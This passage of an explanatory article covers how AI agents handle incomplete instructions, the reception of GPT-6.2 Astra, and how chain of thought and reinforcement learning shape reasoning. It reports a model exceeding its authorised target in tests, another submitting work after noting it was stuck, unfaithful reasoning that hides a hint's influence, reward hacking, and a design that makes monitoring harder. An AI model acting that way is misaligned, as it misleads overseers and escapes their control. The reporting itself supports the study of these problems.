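| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

The drop is this large partly because an agent that resolves four gaps out of five still fails. Measuring the share of gaps resolved gives credit for partial success. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61.2% of them in the database tasks and GPT-5.4 resolved 22.7%, while no model reached 50% in software. When they failed, the GPT models usually went ahead on a mistaken assumption without detecting the gap, while Claude sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted its work anyway.

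An agent could find more gaps by asking about everything, but users would not tolerate that. Trinh and colleagues therefore combined the share of gaps resolved, R, with the share of questions that were relevant, P, in the score 2PR / (P + R). An agent that resolved four gaps out of five with 50 questions, of which 8% were relevant, would score only 14.5%. *CLEAT* (2026), which trains agents to ask for clarification, also separates asking questions from judging when they are needed. Its agent asked a question about 85.6% of vague requests and correctly judged whether a request needed clarification in 83.95% of cases. Other methods that asked questions at similar rates differed substantially in how well they judged when to ask.

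A gap in a request is easier to notice than one that appears during the work. *ClarEval* (2026) creates gaps in the request by rewriting clear coding tasks. For example, a task to find the shortest palindrome that starts with a given string becomes one to find a palindrome "using" the string. Trinh and colleagues placed most of their gaps where a model would find them only during the work. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps when it had access to the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description.

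An agent does not always need to ask. In the shop, it could find the cause of the error in the records. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this situation with 40 software tasks and 24 research tasks. In one example, payments keep timing out and the owner asks for a module that retries them. The request logs show that the shop has usually charged the customer already and lost only the reply, so an agent that follows the instruction literally will charge people twice.

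Each task had five requirements that the agent could discover from the project. One version of the instructions stated all five, and the other stated at most two. GPT-5.6 Sol met all five requirements at its first submission in 64.1% of tasks with the full instructions and 10.9% with the partial ones. For each of the eight leading models in the study, this rate fell by between 53 and 67 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol's average share of requirements met, a less strict measure, also fell, from 88.8% to 48.8%.

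Liu and colleagues examined 100 failures across all twelve models they tested, four of them small, and attributed 72 of the failures to misuse of evidence. In 25, the agent replaced a rule documented in the project with one of its own. In 21, the agent ran a check that printed the problem, but it never corrected the problem. Having the agent write a plan first did not raise the success rate of any of the three models tested this way.

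Partial instructions lowered the leading models' scores more on the research tasks than on the software tasks. The models reached 56% to 81% of their full-information score in software but only 30% to 66% in research. An agent can often discover an unstated software requirement by running the program, but a missing control in an experiment causes no error message, so the agent has to infer from the records that one is needed.

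Such incomplete instructions are common. Liu and colleagues analysed 100 real coding sessions and found that 56% of the opening instructions left out requirements that later proved necessary. An agent could have inferred from the project about half of the useful requirements that users added later.

These studies test only part of judgement. The researchers fixed the correct answer to every gap in advance, so an agent has to notice that the goal is incomplete but seldom has to weigh defensible goals against each other. The simulated users are also language models. Trinh and colleagues tested models that their developers have since replaced, and Liu and colleagues tested no Anthropic or Google Gemini models. Still, the same model did the same task with and without the missing information, so a lack of coding skill cannot explain the difference in results.

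The ability also appears to be trainable. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, with a reward for each relevant question and a penalty for each irrelevant one. The model improved at both asking questions and completing new tasks, and training on database queries alone also improved its questions in software tasks. It had repeated practice with prompt and clear feedback, as Kahneman and Klein's conditions require, but nobody gave it a rule for when to ask.

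### The reception of GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI has claimed progress on unclear tasks for several models in a row. In April 2026 its president, Greg Brockman, said GPT-5.5 could "look at an unclear problem" and work out what had to happen next, NDTV reported. The results for the later GPT-5.6 Sol suggest this was true of far fewer problems than he implied. In September OpenAI announced "substantial improvements in understanding user intent" in GPT-6 Astra. In one test of this, the company gave models difficult or impossible tasks and measured how often they went beyond their authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This is evidence that GPT-6 Astra respects a stated limit, which is different from working out what the user wants but has not stated.

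OpenAI says that documents written by GPT-6.2 Astra more closely follow a customer's templates and the conventions of a field. On GDPval v2, OpenAI's internal benchmark of long professional projects, the model scored 6.2 points above its predecessor. It also ranks near the top on outside measures. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports that Astra scored 62 on a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, compared with 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 60 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

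Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews new AI models on his blog, was more critical in late November. He writes that Astra has "very high intelligence" and "very low wisdom", and that it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. He finds it highly useful when people "set the situation up so wisdom is not needed". In Simon's terms, Astra is then solving a problem that the user has already structured.

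This is one commentator's view, though he quotes others who share it. Every, a company of about 30 people that tests models on its own work, reported that nobody on its team loved the model and that it stopped too soon when building complete programs. Other users Mowshowitz quotes praised it, especially for mathematics and other problems that depend on logic. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported that Astra scored 37.6% on the alignment part of a professional benchmark, four times the previous best, partly because it asked for permission before acting. Mowshowitz doubts that the measure captures much of what matters.

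OpenAI partly concedes the criticism. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company has "more work ahead of us on making the models nice to work with". That could refer to tone as much as to judgement, and users' posts are a poor sample for telling the two apart. But Mowshowitz's complaint is compatible with OpenAI's scores. For instance, the legal benchmark on which Astra more than doubled Fable 5.2's pass rate includes a detailed brief, and Liu and colleagues found that a model can do well with a full specification and badly with a partial one. Giving GPT-6.2 Astra the same tasks with both kinds of instructions would be a fairer test of Mowshowitz's claim than the reviews or the launch benchmarks.

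## Why writing out steps lets a model compute more

Much of the praise for GPT-6.2 Astra was for its work on mathematics and other problems that depend on logic. Models usually solve such problems by writing many dependent steps before they answer. Writing the steps helps, as it did in the pencil problem, because a model can do only a limited amount of work in sequence before it has to produce each token.

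### Layers and forward passes

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use a design called a transformer. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer recalculates a token's list from the previous layer's results for that token and the tokens before it. The last layer gives the probabilities for the next token. One trip through the stack is called a forward pass.

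A model uses the same number of layers however hard the question is. *The Specter Of Neuralese*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says leading models probably have around 100. Within a layer, a computer can process all the tokens of a question at the same time, but each layer needs the output of the one below it. A longer question therefore adds calculations that can run in parallel but no more sequential steps, as He, Fan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Ceiling of a Task*.

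Writing a token gets around this limit. The new token becomes part of the input, so a result that took every layer to compute is available to the first layer on the next pass. A model that writes 500 tokens can do up to 500 passes of computation in sequence.

### Five cups

Suppose five cups, A to E, stand in a row, and someone swaps two of them at a time. Which cup is in the second position after six swaps?

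| Swap | Positions swapped | Order afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | A B C D E |
| 1 | 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 | 2 and 5 | B E C D A |
| 3 | 3 and 5 | B E A D C |
| 4 | 1 and 3 | A E B D C |
| 5 | 4 and 5 | A E B C D |
| 6 | 2 and 4 | A C B E D |

A model that answers at once must work out "C" in one forward pass from only the starting order and the list of swaps. A model that writes out the last column line by line only has to apply one swap at each step to the line it just wrote. This is still true after a thousand swaps, although the model also has to keep its place in the list.

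With two cups there would be a shortcut, because the result depends only on whether the number of swaps is odd or even, and a transformer can count many tokens in parallel. With five cups, the order of the swaps matters too. Making the first two swaps in the table in the opposite order would give E A C D B instead of B E C D A. Shortcuts that need only a fixed number of layers exist for up to four cups, but nobody knows of one for five. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) notes that tracking five or more objects is as hard as any other tracking problem in its class, so a shortcut for the cups would work for the whole class.

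A model can save some time by combining swaps in pairs. One part of a layer could work out the joint effect of swaps 1 and 2 while another does the same for 3 and 4, and later layers could combine the results. A thousand swaps would need about ten rounds. The number of rounds still grows with the number of swaps, so any fixed number of layers will eventually be too few, but 100 layers could in principle handle a very long list.

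In practice, models that answer immediately fail much sooner. Lee (2026), in *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, gave Qwen3.8-27B sequences in which each event could rearrange all five items. On sequences with two rearrangements, the model got 3 of 100 right without visible reasoning, usually repeating the second rearrangement as its answer, and 96 of 100 right when it wrote out steps. With written steps, it made no mistakes on sequences of 8, 16 and 32 rearrangements, writing about 240 tokens for each one.

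Lee also asked ten models to track five people through up to 1,000 room swaps without running code. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol answered correctly for all five of the longest documents, while four models got none of them right. The table gives the median number of reasoning tokens for two of the successful models.

| Swaps | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3,092 | 2,389 |
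| 300 | 9,037 | 8,169 |
| 1,000 | 27,661 | 15,534 |

Sonnet used about 30 tokens per swap at every length, which is consistent with writing a short line for each swap. The test is small, and one of the five longest documents ends with everyone back where they started, so a model could get that one right by ignoring the swaps.

The models had little trouble reading the individual swaps. In another version of the test, they only listed who had swapped with whom, and an ordinary program applied the swaps in order. Eight of the models Lee tested this way solved all five of the 1,000-swap documents, including GPT-4.1 mini, which had no chain of thought. Two much smaller models, with 4 billion weights each, solved three of the five. Sonnet's median time fell from 136 seconds to 10.

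### What the theorems prove

Theorists study these limits by comparing a transformer with a circuit, a network of simple logic gates in which each gate combines inputs or the outputs of earlier gates. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path through it. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in earlier work that a transformer answering at once can solve only problems that circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve. Most researchers believe that such circuits cannot track five cups, but nobody has proved it. If they are right, no setting of the weights would let a transformer solve the cups puzzle at every length without writing out steps.

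*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that how much more a transformer can compute by writing out steps depends on how fast the number of steps grows with the length of the input, n.

| Written steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems within reach of fixed-depth circuits |
| In proportion to log n | At most slightly more, with no known practical example |
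| In proportion to n | Anything a finite-state machine can solve, including the cups |
| Up to a fixed power of n, such as n² | Exactly the problems that an algorithm can solve in a time limited by a fixed power of n |

A finite-state machine reads its input one symbol at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states. A machine that tracks the order of five cups has 120 states, one for each possible order, and each swap of cups moves it from one state to another.

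The results in the last two rows assume a small change to how layers rescale their inputs and an idealised form of attention, the operation by which a layer draws on earlier tokens. The idealised form gives equal weight to some tokens and ignores the rest. The limits on what transformers can solve do not depend on either assumption, but all the results assume that the numbers inside the model gain digits slowly as the text gets longer.

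Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved that T written steps are enough to simulate any circuit with T gates. Their proof describes a transformer that does it:

1. The model's code for each position in the text stores the type of the next gate and where its two inputs are.
2. Attention fetches the two input values, which are either part of the question or tokens the model has already written.
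3. The rest of the layer computes the gate's output.
4. The model writes that output as its next token, so later gates can use it.

The fourth step matters most because writing a value back resets its depth to zero, so the last gate in a path of 10,000 takes no more layers to compute than the first.

Li and colleagues assume that the model stores each number with a fixed number of digits, which is closer to real hardware. This tightens the limit on what a model can compute when it answers at once, so the result for five cups no longer rests on an unproven conjecture. Even the odd-or-even shortcut for two cups fails once the list of swaps is long enough. But their construction may use different weights for each input length, and the list of numbers representing each token has to grow slowly with that length.

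Li and colleagues also trained small transformers to combine rearrangements of five items. Without written steps, accuracy was mostly about 20%, the same as guessing one item out of five, but even models with few layers learned the task when they wrote out the steps. To test whether the steps helped only by providing more information during training, the researchers trained other models to predict every intermediate result without being able to read back their earlier results. Those models did not learn to solve the task well.

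These theorems establish that suitable weights exist. He and colleagues instead prove a limit for any transformer, however it was trained. If its chain of thought is replaced with text that doesn't depend on the chain's content, the model can do no better than a circuit of fixed depth. On the hardest tracking problems, the model can then only guess once the input is long enough. Repeating "Let me think." improved Gemini 2.5 Flash's recall, but it cannot replace writing out the intermediate orders of the cups.

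None of this shows what a model will learn in training. A model might have enough layers to do a task in one pass and still never learn to do it. This probably explains Qwen's failure on two rearrangements, since combining two needs only one round, and Lee warns that the theorem does not explain errors on short inputs. Learning to use written steps can also fail. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) notes that ordinary training on five-object swaps can get stuck because a few tokens matter far more than the rest.

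### Two-step recall

Earlier models had a similar problem with questions that combine two facts. To name the currency of the country where Pelé was born, a model needs to recall that he was born in Brazil and that Brazil uses the real. In 2022 Press and colleagues measured how often a model got the combined question wrong when it could supply both facts separately, and called this share the compositionality gap. The gap was about 40% across the GPT-3 family and did not shrink as the models got larger, but prompting a model to write and answer its own follow-up questions narrowed it.

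In 2024 Balesni and colleagues trained models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts, so that the answers could not already be in the training text, and then asked questions that required combining two of those facts. When the two facts had appeared in separate documents, the models could answer if they wrote out the first fact, but otherwise did no better than chance. When the facts had appeared together, the models could sometimes answer without writing out any steps.

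A model with dozens of layers has more than enough depth for two steps, so the theorems do not explain these failures either. One possible explanation is that the model finds the first fact in a late layer, after it has passed the layers that could have supplied the second. Writing "Brazil" feeds that fact back in at the first layer, so those earlier layers can use it. Both studies tested models without reasoning training, so their figures should not be applied to the models of late 2026.

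### Whether the written steps produce the answer

If a task needs more sequential work than a model can do in one pass, a correct answer has to depend on the text the model wrote before answering. That text may still be an inaccurate or incomplete account of how the model reached its answer, and on easier tasks the model may not need the text at all.

Removing the chain of thought and making a model answer without it tests whether the model depends on it. He et al. did this with openly available reasoning models of 1.5 billion to 32 billion weights. Accuracy on the MATH-500 and AIME problems fell by between 52 and 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences of the chain did no harm, but shuffling its tokens lowered accuracy as much as deleting the chain. Some of the drop could come from the unfamiliar format, since these models rarely have to answer without a chain. Still, accuracy should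 not have fallen so much if the models had already computed their answers before writing.

In 2025, Anthropic tested honesty more directly in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Chen and colleagues. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. If a model switched to the suggested answer, the hint had probably influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. When a model didn't mention the hint, the rest of its chain may still have contributed to the answer, but a reader would have missed something that probably changed it. Newer models from both companies may behave differently.

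Training could in principle correct this, but the usual method scores only the final answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, examined what such training does to the chain, using two measures. The first, causal importance, is how much the chain changes the model's answer. The researchers cut the chain off after each token and recorded the probability that the model would then give its eventual answer:

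CIR = (1/T) Σₖ JS(pₖ, p_T)

Here T is the number of tokens in the chain, pₖ is the probability after the first k tokens, and p_T is the probability after all of them. JS measures the difference between the two probabilities and is zero when they are equal. If a model would have answered "15" to the pencil problem with the same confidence at every point in its chain, the score is zero.

The second measure, sufficiency, tests whether the chain contains enough to reach an answer. The researchers deleted the answer from the chain and gave the rest to another model, GPT-4o mini, once with the question and once without. The chain passes if GPT-4o mini gives the same answer both times. For example, "7 × 12 = 84, 3 × 23 = 69, 84 − 69" should pass, but "multiply, then subtract" should not. The test is lenient because a chain can pass with some of its steps missing.

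Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion weights, on 40 kinds of puzzle. Training raised overall accuracy, but the causal importance of the written reasoning fell on 19 tasks and its sufficiency fell on 17. On 18 tasks, causal importance was below 0.1 after training, so the model had more or less chosen its answer before writing anything.

To test whether those chains helped, the researchers trained the same model to answer directly. The version that reasoned was about 5 percentage points less accurate on average on tasks where both measures ended low, but 18 points more accurate on the other tasks. This fits the serial-computation argument, since a model has little need for its chain on a puzzle it can learn to solve in one pass.

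The problem also seems fixable. Training first on 64 worked solutions from a stronger model raised causal importance from about 0.05 to 0.4 on eight tasks where it had been close to zero. Adding either measure to the reward improved both measures and left accuracy about the same. The experiments used small models and short puzzles, so the counts of 19 and 17 are weak evidence of how often a flagship model's chain of reasoning doesn't contribute to its answer.

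### Reasoning without readable text

A model can also feed a result back without writing a token. In a looped transformer, the output of a group of layers goes through the same layers again before the model produces a token. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about model design, cites Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs its 22 layers twice for an effective depth of 44. Ouro, from ByteDance, runs 48 layers four times. The intermediate results are lists of numbers, which people cannot read directly.

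Loops appear to help more with reasoning than with recall. The Decoder's *Math needs thinking time, everyday knowledge needs memory* describes a research model with about 200 million weights in which each layer could repeat its work up to three times. This raised its maths scores by 22% but barely helped with everyday knowledge. Looped models can also write out steps, and they would need to do so to track the cups at every length, because a fixed number of loops is still a fixed depth.

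In September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had used this method in GPT-6 Astra. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future…*, reports that the method applies to only part of the model, and that OpenAI researchers said they had limited it to keep the reasoning legible. Raschka considers The Information's report likely but unconfirmed. He quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the depth of the computation in the company's leading models is "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a depth OpenAI could have reached with ordinary layers. OpenAI also acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor in some tests, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

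Pachocki promised more details about the design, and he made his statement before the release of GPT-6.2 Astra. Outsiders cannot check his figure, but if it is right, GPT-6 Astra does at most about twice as much sequential work per token as GPT-4 did. A long chain of thought adds much more sequential work. For example, Claude Sonnet 5.5 made more than 27,000 extra passes to follow 1,000 room swaps.

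## How models are trained to reason, and whether training adds ability

The theorems about written steps prove that some setting of the weights would let a transformer make good use of its chain of thought. Developers still have to find such a setting, mainly by training the model to imitate worked solutions or by rewarding its successful attempts at problems. Most of the gains in reasoning models come from rewards, but researchers disagree about whether rewards give a model new abilities or only make it use existing ones more reliably.

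### Imitating worked solutions

Imitation uses the same formula as pretraining, but on more carefully chosen text. Developers collect problems with full solutions and adjust the model's weights to make each token of a solution more probable, given the problem and the tokens before it. After training on enough solutions like "7 × 12 = 84, 3 × 23 = 69, 84 − 69 = 15", a model will write out the intermediate results without being asked to.

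People who can write good solutions are expensive to hire. Their solutions also often leave out the places where they checked or reconsidered a step, as Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *DeepSeek-R1*. A model that imitates these solutions gets little practice at recovering from its own mistakes.

Developers can get solutions more cheaply by having a model write them. The model writes several solutions to each problem, and developers discard those with a wrong final answer and train on the rest. DeepSeek collected about 600,000 reasoning examples for R1 this way, and the mathematical ones average about 6,000 tokens. The method works only if the model can already solve some of the problems, and a solution that reaches the right answer through a mistake can still pass the filter.

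### Rewards for steps and rewards for outcomes

Suppose a model works the pencil problem as 7 × 12 = 74, 3 × 23 = 59 and 74 − 59 = 15. The two mistakes cancel out, so the final answer is correct. An outcome reward, which depends only on that answer, would give this attempt full marks. A process reward scores each step, so it would give the first step a low score.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI compared reward models trained on individual steps with reward models trained only on final answers. A reward model outputs a score instead of text. To train the first kind, people labelled about 800,000 steps in model-written solutions to maths problems. The reward model then estimated the probability that each step was correct and multiplied the estimates, so a solution whose three steps scored 0.99, 0.95 and 0.60 would get 0.56 overall. For each test problem,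 the researchers chose the highest-scoring of many solutions. The chosen solution was correct for 78% of the problems, compared with 72% when the reward model had learned only from final answers.

That is good evidence that step scores help to choose among finished solutions. Lightman and colleagues did not use the scores to train the model that wrote the solutions. Training is a harder test of the scores, because a model in training can learn to exploit weaknesses in whatever scores it, which is called reward hacking. For example, if a reward model gave high scores to short, obvious steps, the model in training would learn to pad its solutions with them.

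Guo and colleagues say they used no learned reward model on reasoning tasks, for either steps or outcomes, because of reward hacking. Retraining the reward model as the solver learned to exploit its weaknesses would also have required more computation and complicated the process. In *SARL*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) add that step labels are expensive to collect and of little use for open-ended tasks, which have no agreed definition of a correct step.

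### Verifiable rewards and GRPO

DeepSeek relied instead on verifiable rewards, which come from automatic checks such as comparing answers with known ones and running tests on code. Its training problems included 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 from programming competitions, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they are difficult to check.

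Its training algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. One round goes like this:

1. The model writes a group of attempts at the same problem. DeepSeek used groups of 16.
2. A program gives each attempt a reward, such as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The program turns each reward into an advantage, which measures how much better or worse the attempt did than the rest of its group.
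4. The weights change so that the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage become more probable, and those in attempts with a negative advantage less probable.

The advantage of attempt i is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose two of eight attempts are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each right attempt gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73 and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The table gives the results for other groups of eight.

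| Right attempts out of 8 | Advantage of each right attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Training reinforces a successful attempt most strongly when the other attempts in its group fail. But if all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the rewards don't favor any attempt over another. If a model solves a problem with probability p, a group of G independent attempts contains both successes and failures with probability 1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G. Nearly every group of eight is therefore useful when the model solves the problem half the time, but only about 15% are when it solves the problem 2% of the time.

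GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so it would reinforce "7 × 12 = 74" along with the rest of the lucky solution. Lucky answers are common on multiple-choice questions. Eight blind guesses at a four-option question would include two right answers on average, and in that case each right answer would get an advantage of +1.73. Over thousands of problems, training should still favor sound reasoning because it succeeds more often than guessing. But the reward doesn't require the written steps to be sound, or even to affect the answer.

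GRPO has two safeguards against changing the model too much in one round. It stops rewarding a change in a token's probability once the change passes a set limit, and it penalises the model for differing from a reference copy of itself. DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with a newer one every 400 updates so that the model could still change a lot over the whole run.

An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second model, usually of similar size, to predict the eventual reward from an unfinished attempt. This is difficult for long chains of thought, because the model may later abandon what it wrote at the start. GRPO needs no second model because it compares each attempt's reward with the group's average instead. In DeepSeek's test on maths problems, a carefully tuned PPO performed almost as well as GRPO, so GRPO's main advantage may be that it needs less computation.

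### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

To find out how much a model could learn from rewards alone, DeepSeek skipped imitation and trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying GRPO directly to a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. The model was told to write its reasoning before its answer, and was rewarded for correct answers and for keeping to that format. Over 10,400 updates, its average accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised this to 86.7%.

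The model's answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the reward did not depend on length. DeepSeek influenced this growth by raising the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at update 8,200, when both answer length and accuracy jumped.

At one point in training, the model suddenly began using the word "wait" much more often when it reconsidered its work. Guo and colleagues call this an "aha moment" and present it as a strategy the model developed for itself. They also report that the pretraining text included a large amount of mathematics and code, and that some of the web pages used contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. They suggest that this exposure let the base model generate plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could select the good ones. The base model may therefore have already been able to reconsider its work, and the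 rewards may only have made it do so more often.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek built the released model, R1, in four stages that alternated imitation with reinforcement learning. The table shows scores for R1-Zero and for R1 after each stage. IF-Eval tests whether a model follows instructions, and AlpacaEval uses another model to judge which of two answers is better.

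| Model or stage | AIME 2024 | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval 2.0 | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 46.6% | 24.7% | 30.3% |
| Imitation of a few thousand readable solutions | 59.0% | 71.7% | 50.1% | 17.8% |
| Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0% | 72.0% | 55.8% | 28.2% |
| Imitation of about 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 78.1% | 62.1% | 24.9% |
| Reinforcement learning on reasoning and general requests | 79.8% | 83.3% | 87.6% | 30.1% |

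The final R1 was far better than R1-Zero at following instructions and writing answers that a judge preferred, but only two points better on AIME and no better at recalling facts on SimpleQA. Someone who compared the two in conversation could easily have mistaken R1's better manner for better reasoning. The second stage of training, by contrast, added 15 points on AIME but barely improved instruction following.

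### What pass@k measures

R1-Zero's rise on AIME shows that it became much more likely to solve a problem on one attempt. To find out whether training also makes new problems solvable, researchers use pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Making exactly k attempts would give a noisy estimate. They therefore make a larger number, n, count the correct ones, c, and calculate:

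pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, so the fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct attempt. If 2 of 10 attempts are correct, 56 of the 120 possible sets of three contain no correct attempt, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%. A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems.

When each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that answers a problem correctly 2% of the time has a pass@1 of 2% but a pass@256 of 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or 99.4%. By this measure, the model can solve a problem that it would almost never solve in one attempt.

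A model can fail a problem 256 times and still be able to solve it. If it is right 1% of the time, it would fail every attempt in about 8% of such tests. Lucky guesses can also raise the score when answers are short. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. A model that guesses more varied numbers could therefore score higher at k = 256 without reasoning any better.

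### The case that training adds no new ability

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used this measure to compare models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but as k grew, the base models caught up and often overtook them. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training made models more efficient at finding solutions already within the base model's range, and sometimes narrowed that range.

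An invented example with two problems shows how both results can be true of the same model.

| | Success rate on problem A | Success rate on problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

GRPO can produce this pattern. Most groups of attempts at problem A contain both successes and failures, so the model learns from them, but most groups at problem B contain only failures, so it learns nothing from those. The changes made for problem A may also suppress the unusual approach that occasionally solved B.

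Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, looked for further evidence in how training changes a model's weights. The change to a layer's weights can be written as a sum of simple patterns, ordered by strength. The researchers trained two models with 7 and 8 billion weights on arithmetic puzzles and, every ten updates, kept only the strongest pattern. The models earned lower rewards on the training problems than under ordinary GRPO, but were almost as accurate on the test problems. Ye and colleagues take this as support for the view that RLVR mostly makes sampling more efficient.

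The experiment shows that a model can earn a higher training reward without reasoning better. It is weaker evidence about whether training adds ability, because a simple change to the weights could still let a model solve problems it could not solve before. The discarded patterns also had some use, since removing them from four models trained only with RLVR lowered the models' scores on tests of knowledge and safety.

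### Longer training and a little teaching

The main replies to Yue and colleagues accept much of their evidence but deny that it applies to reinforcement learning in general. *ProRL* (2025), from researchers at Nvidia, argued that earlier training runs were too short and too narrow. The researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 updates on a mixture of mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instructions, and periodically reset the reference copy. The trained model beat its base model across a wide range of k, and solved some kinds of problem that the base model failed at every attempt. This is a direct counterexample to a general limit on what reinforcement learning can add, although the base model was small and may have had little practice with such problems.

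In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) addressed problems on which every attempt fails. They had the model they were training attempt each training problem 256 times, and sorted the problems by how many attempts the first success took. A stronger model wrote solutions to 20 to 43 problems that the first model solved rarely or never, and the first model was trained to imitate them. They then applied GRPO to problems of suitable difficulty. They ran this cycle three times for each of five models. The table shows pass@256 on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, where each problem is worth 3.3 points.

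| Model | Base | Ordinary RLVR | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 46.7% | 50.0% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.0% | 26.7% | 52.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 23.3% | 36.7% | 50.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 53.3% | 36.7% | 60.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 16.7% | 13.3% | 20.0% |

Across three maths benchmarks, the curriculum raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. Counting each model separately, the base models failed all 256 attempts at a problem in 538 cases. Models trained with the curriculum solved 226 of these, but failed 38 problems that the base models had solved.

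Even the results for ordinary RLVR are less negative than Yue's conclusion suggests. Pass@256 rose in seven of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark, fell in six and stayed the same in two.

The curriculum's gain cannot be credited to rewards alone, because the model also imitated new solutions. Cai and colleagues report no results for a model trained on those solutions without reinforcement learning, so the two effects cannot be separated. Yue and colleagues had found that imitating a stronger model can extend the range of problems a model can solve.

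Some of the figures also look odd. The paper gives two different pass@1 scores, 63.9% and 46.1%, for what appears to be the same model on MATH-500. It also gives the base version of DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B a pass@1 of zero on AIME 2024, whereas DeepSeek had reported 86% for that model. A tight limit on answer length could explain the second gap. If so, part of the curriculum's gain may have come from models learning to finish within the limit.

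This evidence suggests that ordinary RLVR mostly helps small models solve more reliably the problems they could already solve occasionally, and that longer training or a few well-chosen examples can help a model solve new ones. We don't know how far this applies to flagship models, because companies train them on many more problems and outsiders cannot compare GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 with their versions from before reinforcement learning.

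Part of the disagreement is over what counts as an ability. A programmer whose tests will identify the one working program in 256 can already use the base model's rare successes. But a patient with a medical question cannot recognise the right answer among 256, so for them a rise from 2% to 80% on the first attempt is as good as a new ability.

### When longer thinking stops helping

A trained model can often become more accurate with more test-time compute. When OpenAI introduced o1 in 2024, it published a chart of AIME accuracy against test-time compute, with compute on a logarithmic scale. Accuracy rose in a roughly straight line, so each further gain of the same size required several times as much compute as the one before.

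Voting among several attempts, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero, helps only when the right answer is the most common one. If a model gives the right answer 2% of the time and one particular wrong answer 30% of the time, a vote among 256 attempts will almost certainly choose the wrong one, even though pass@256 is 99.4%.

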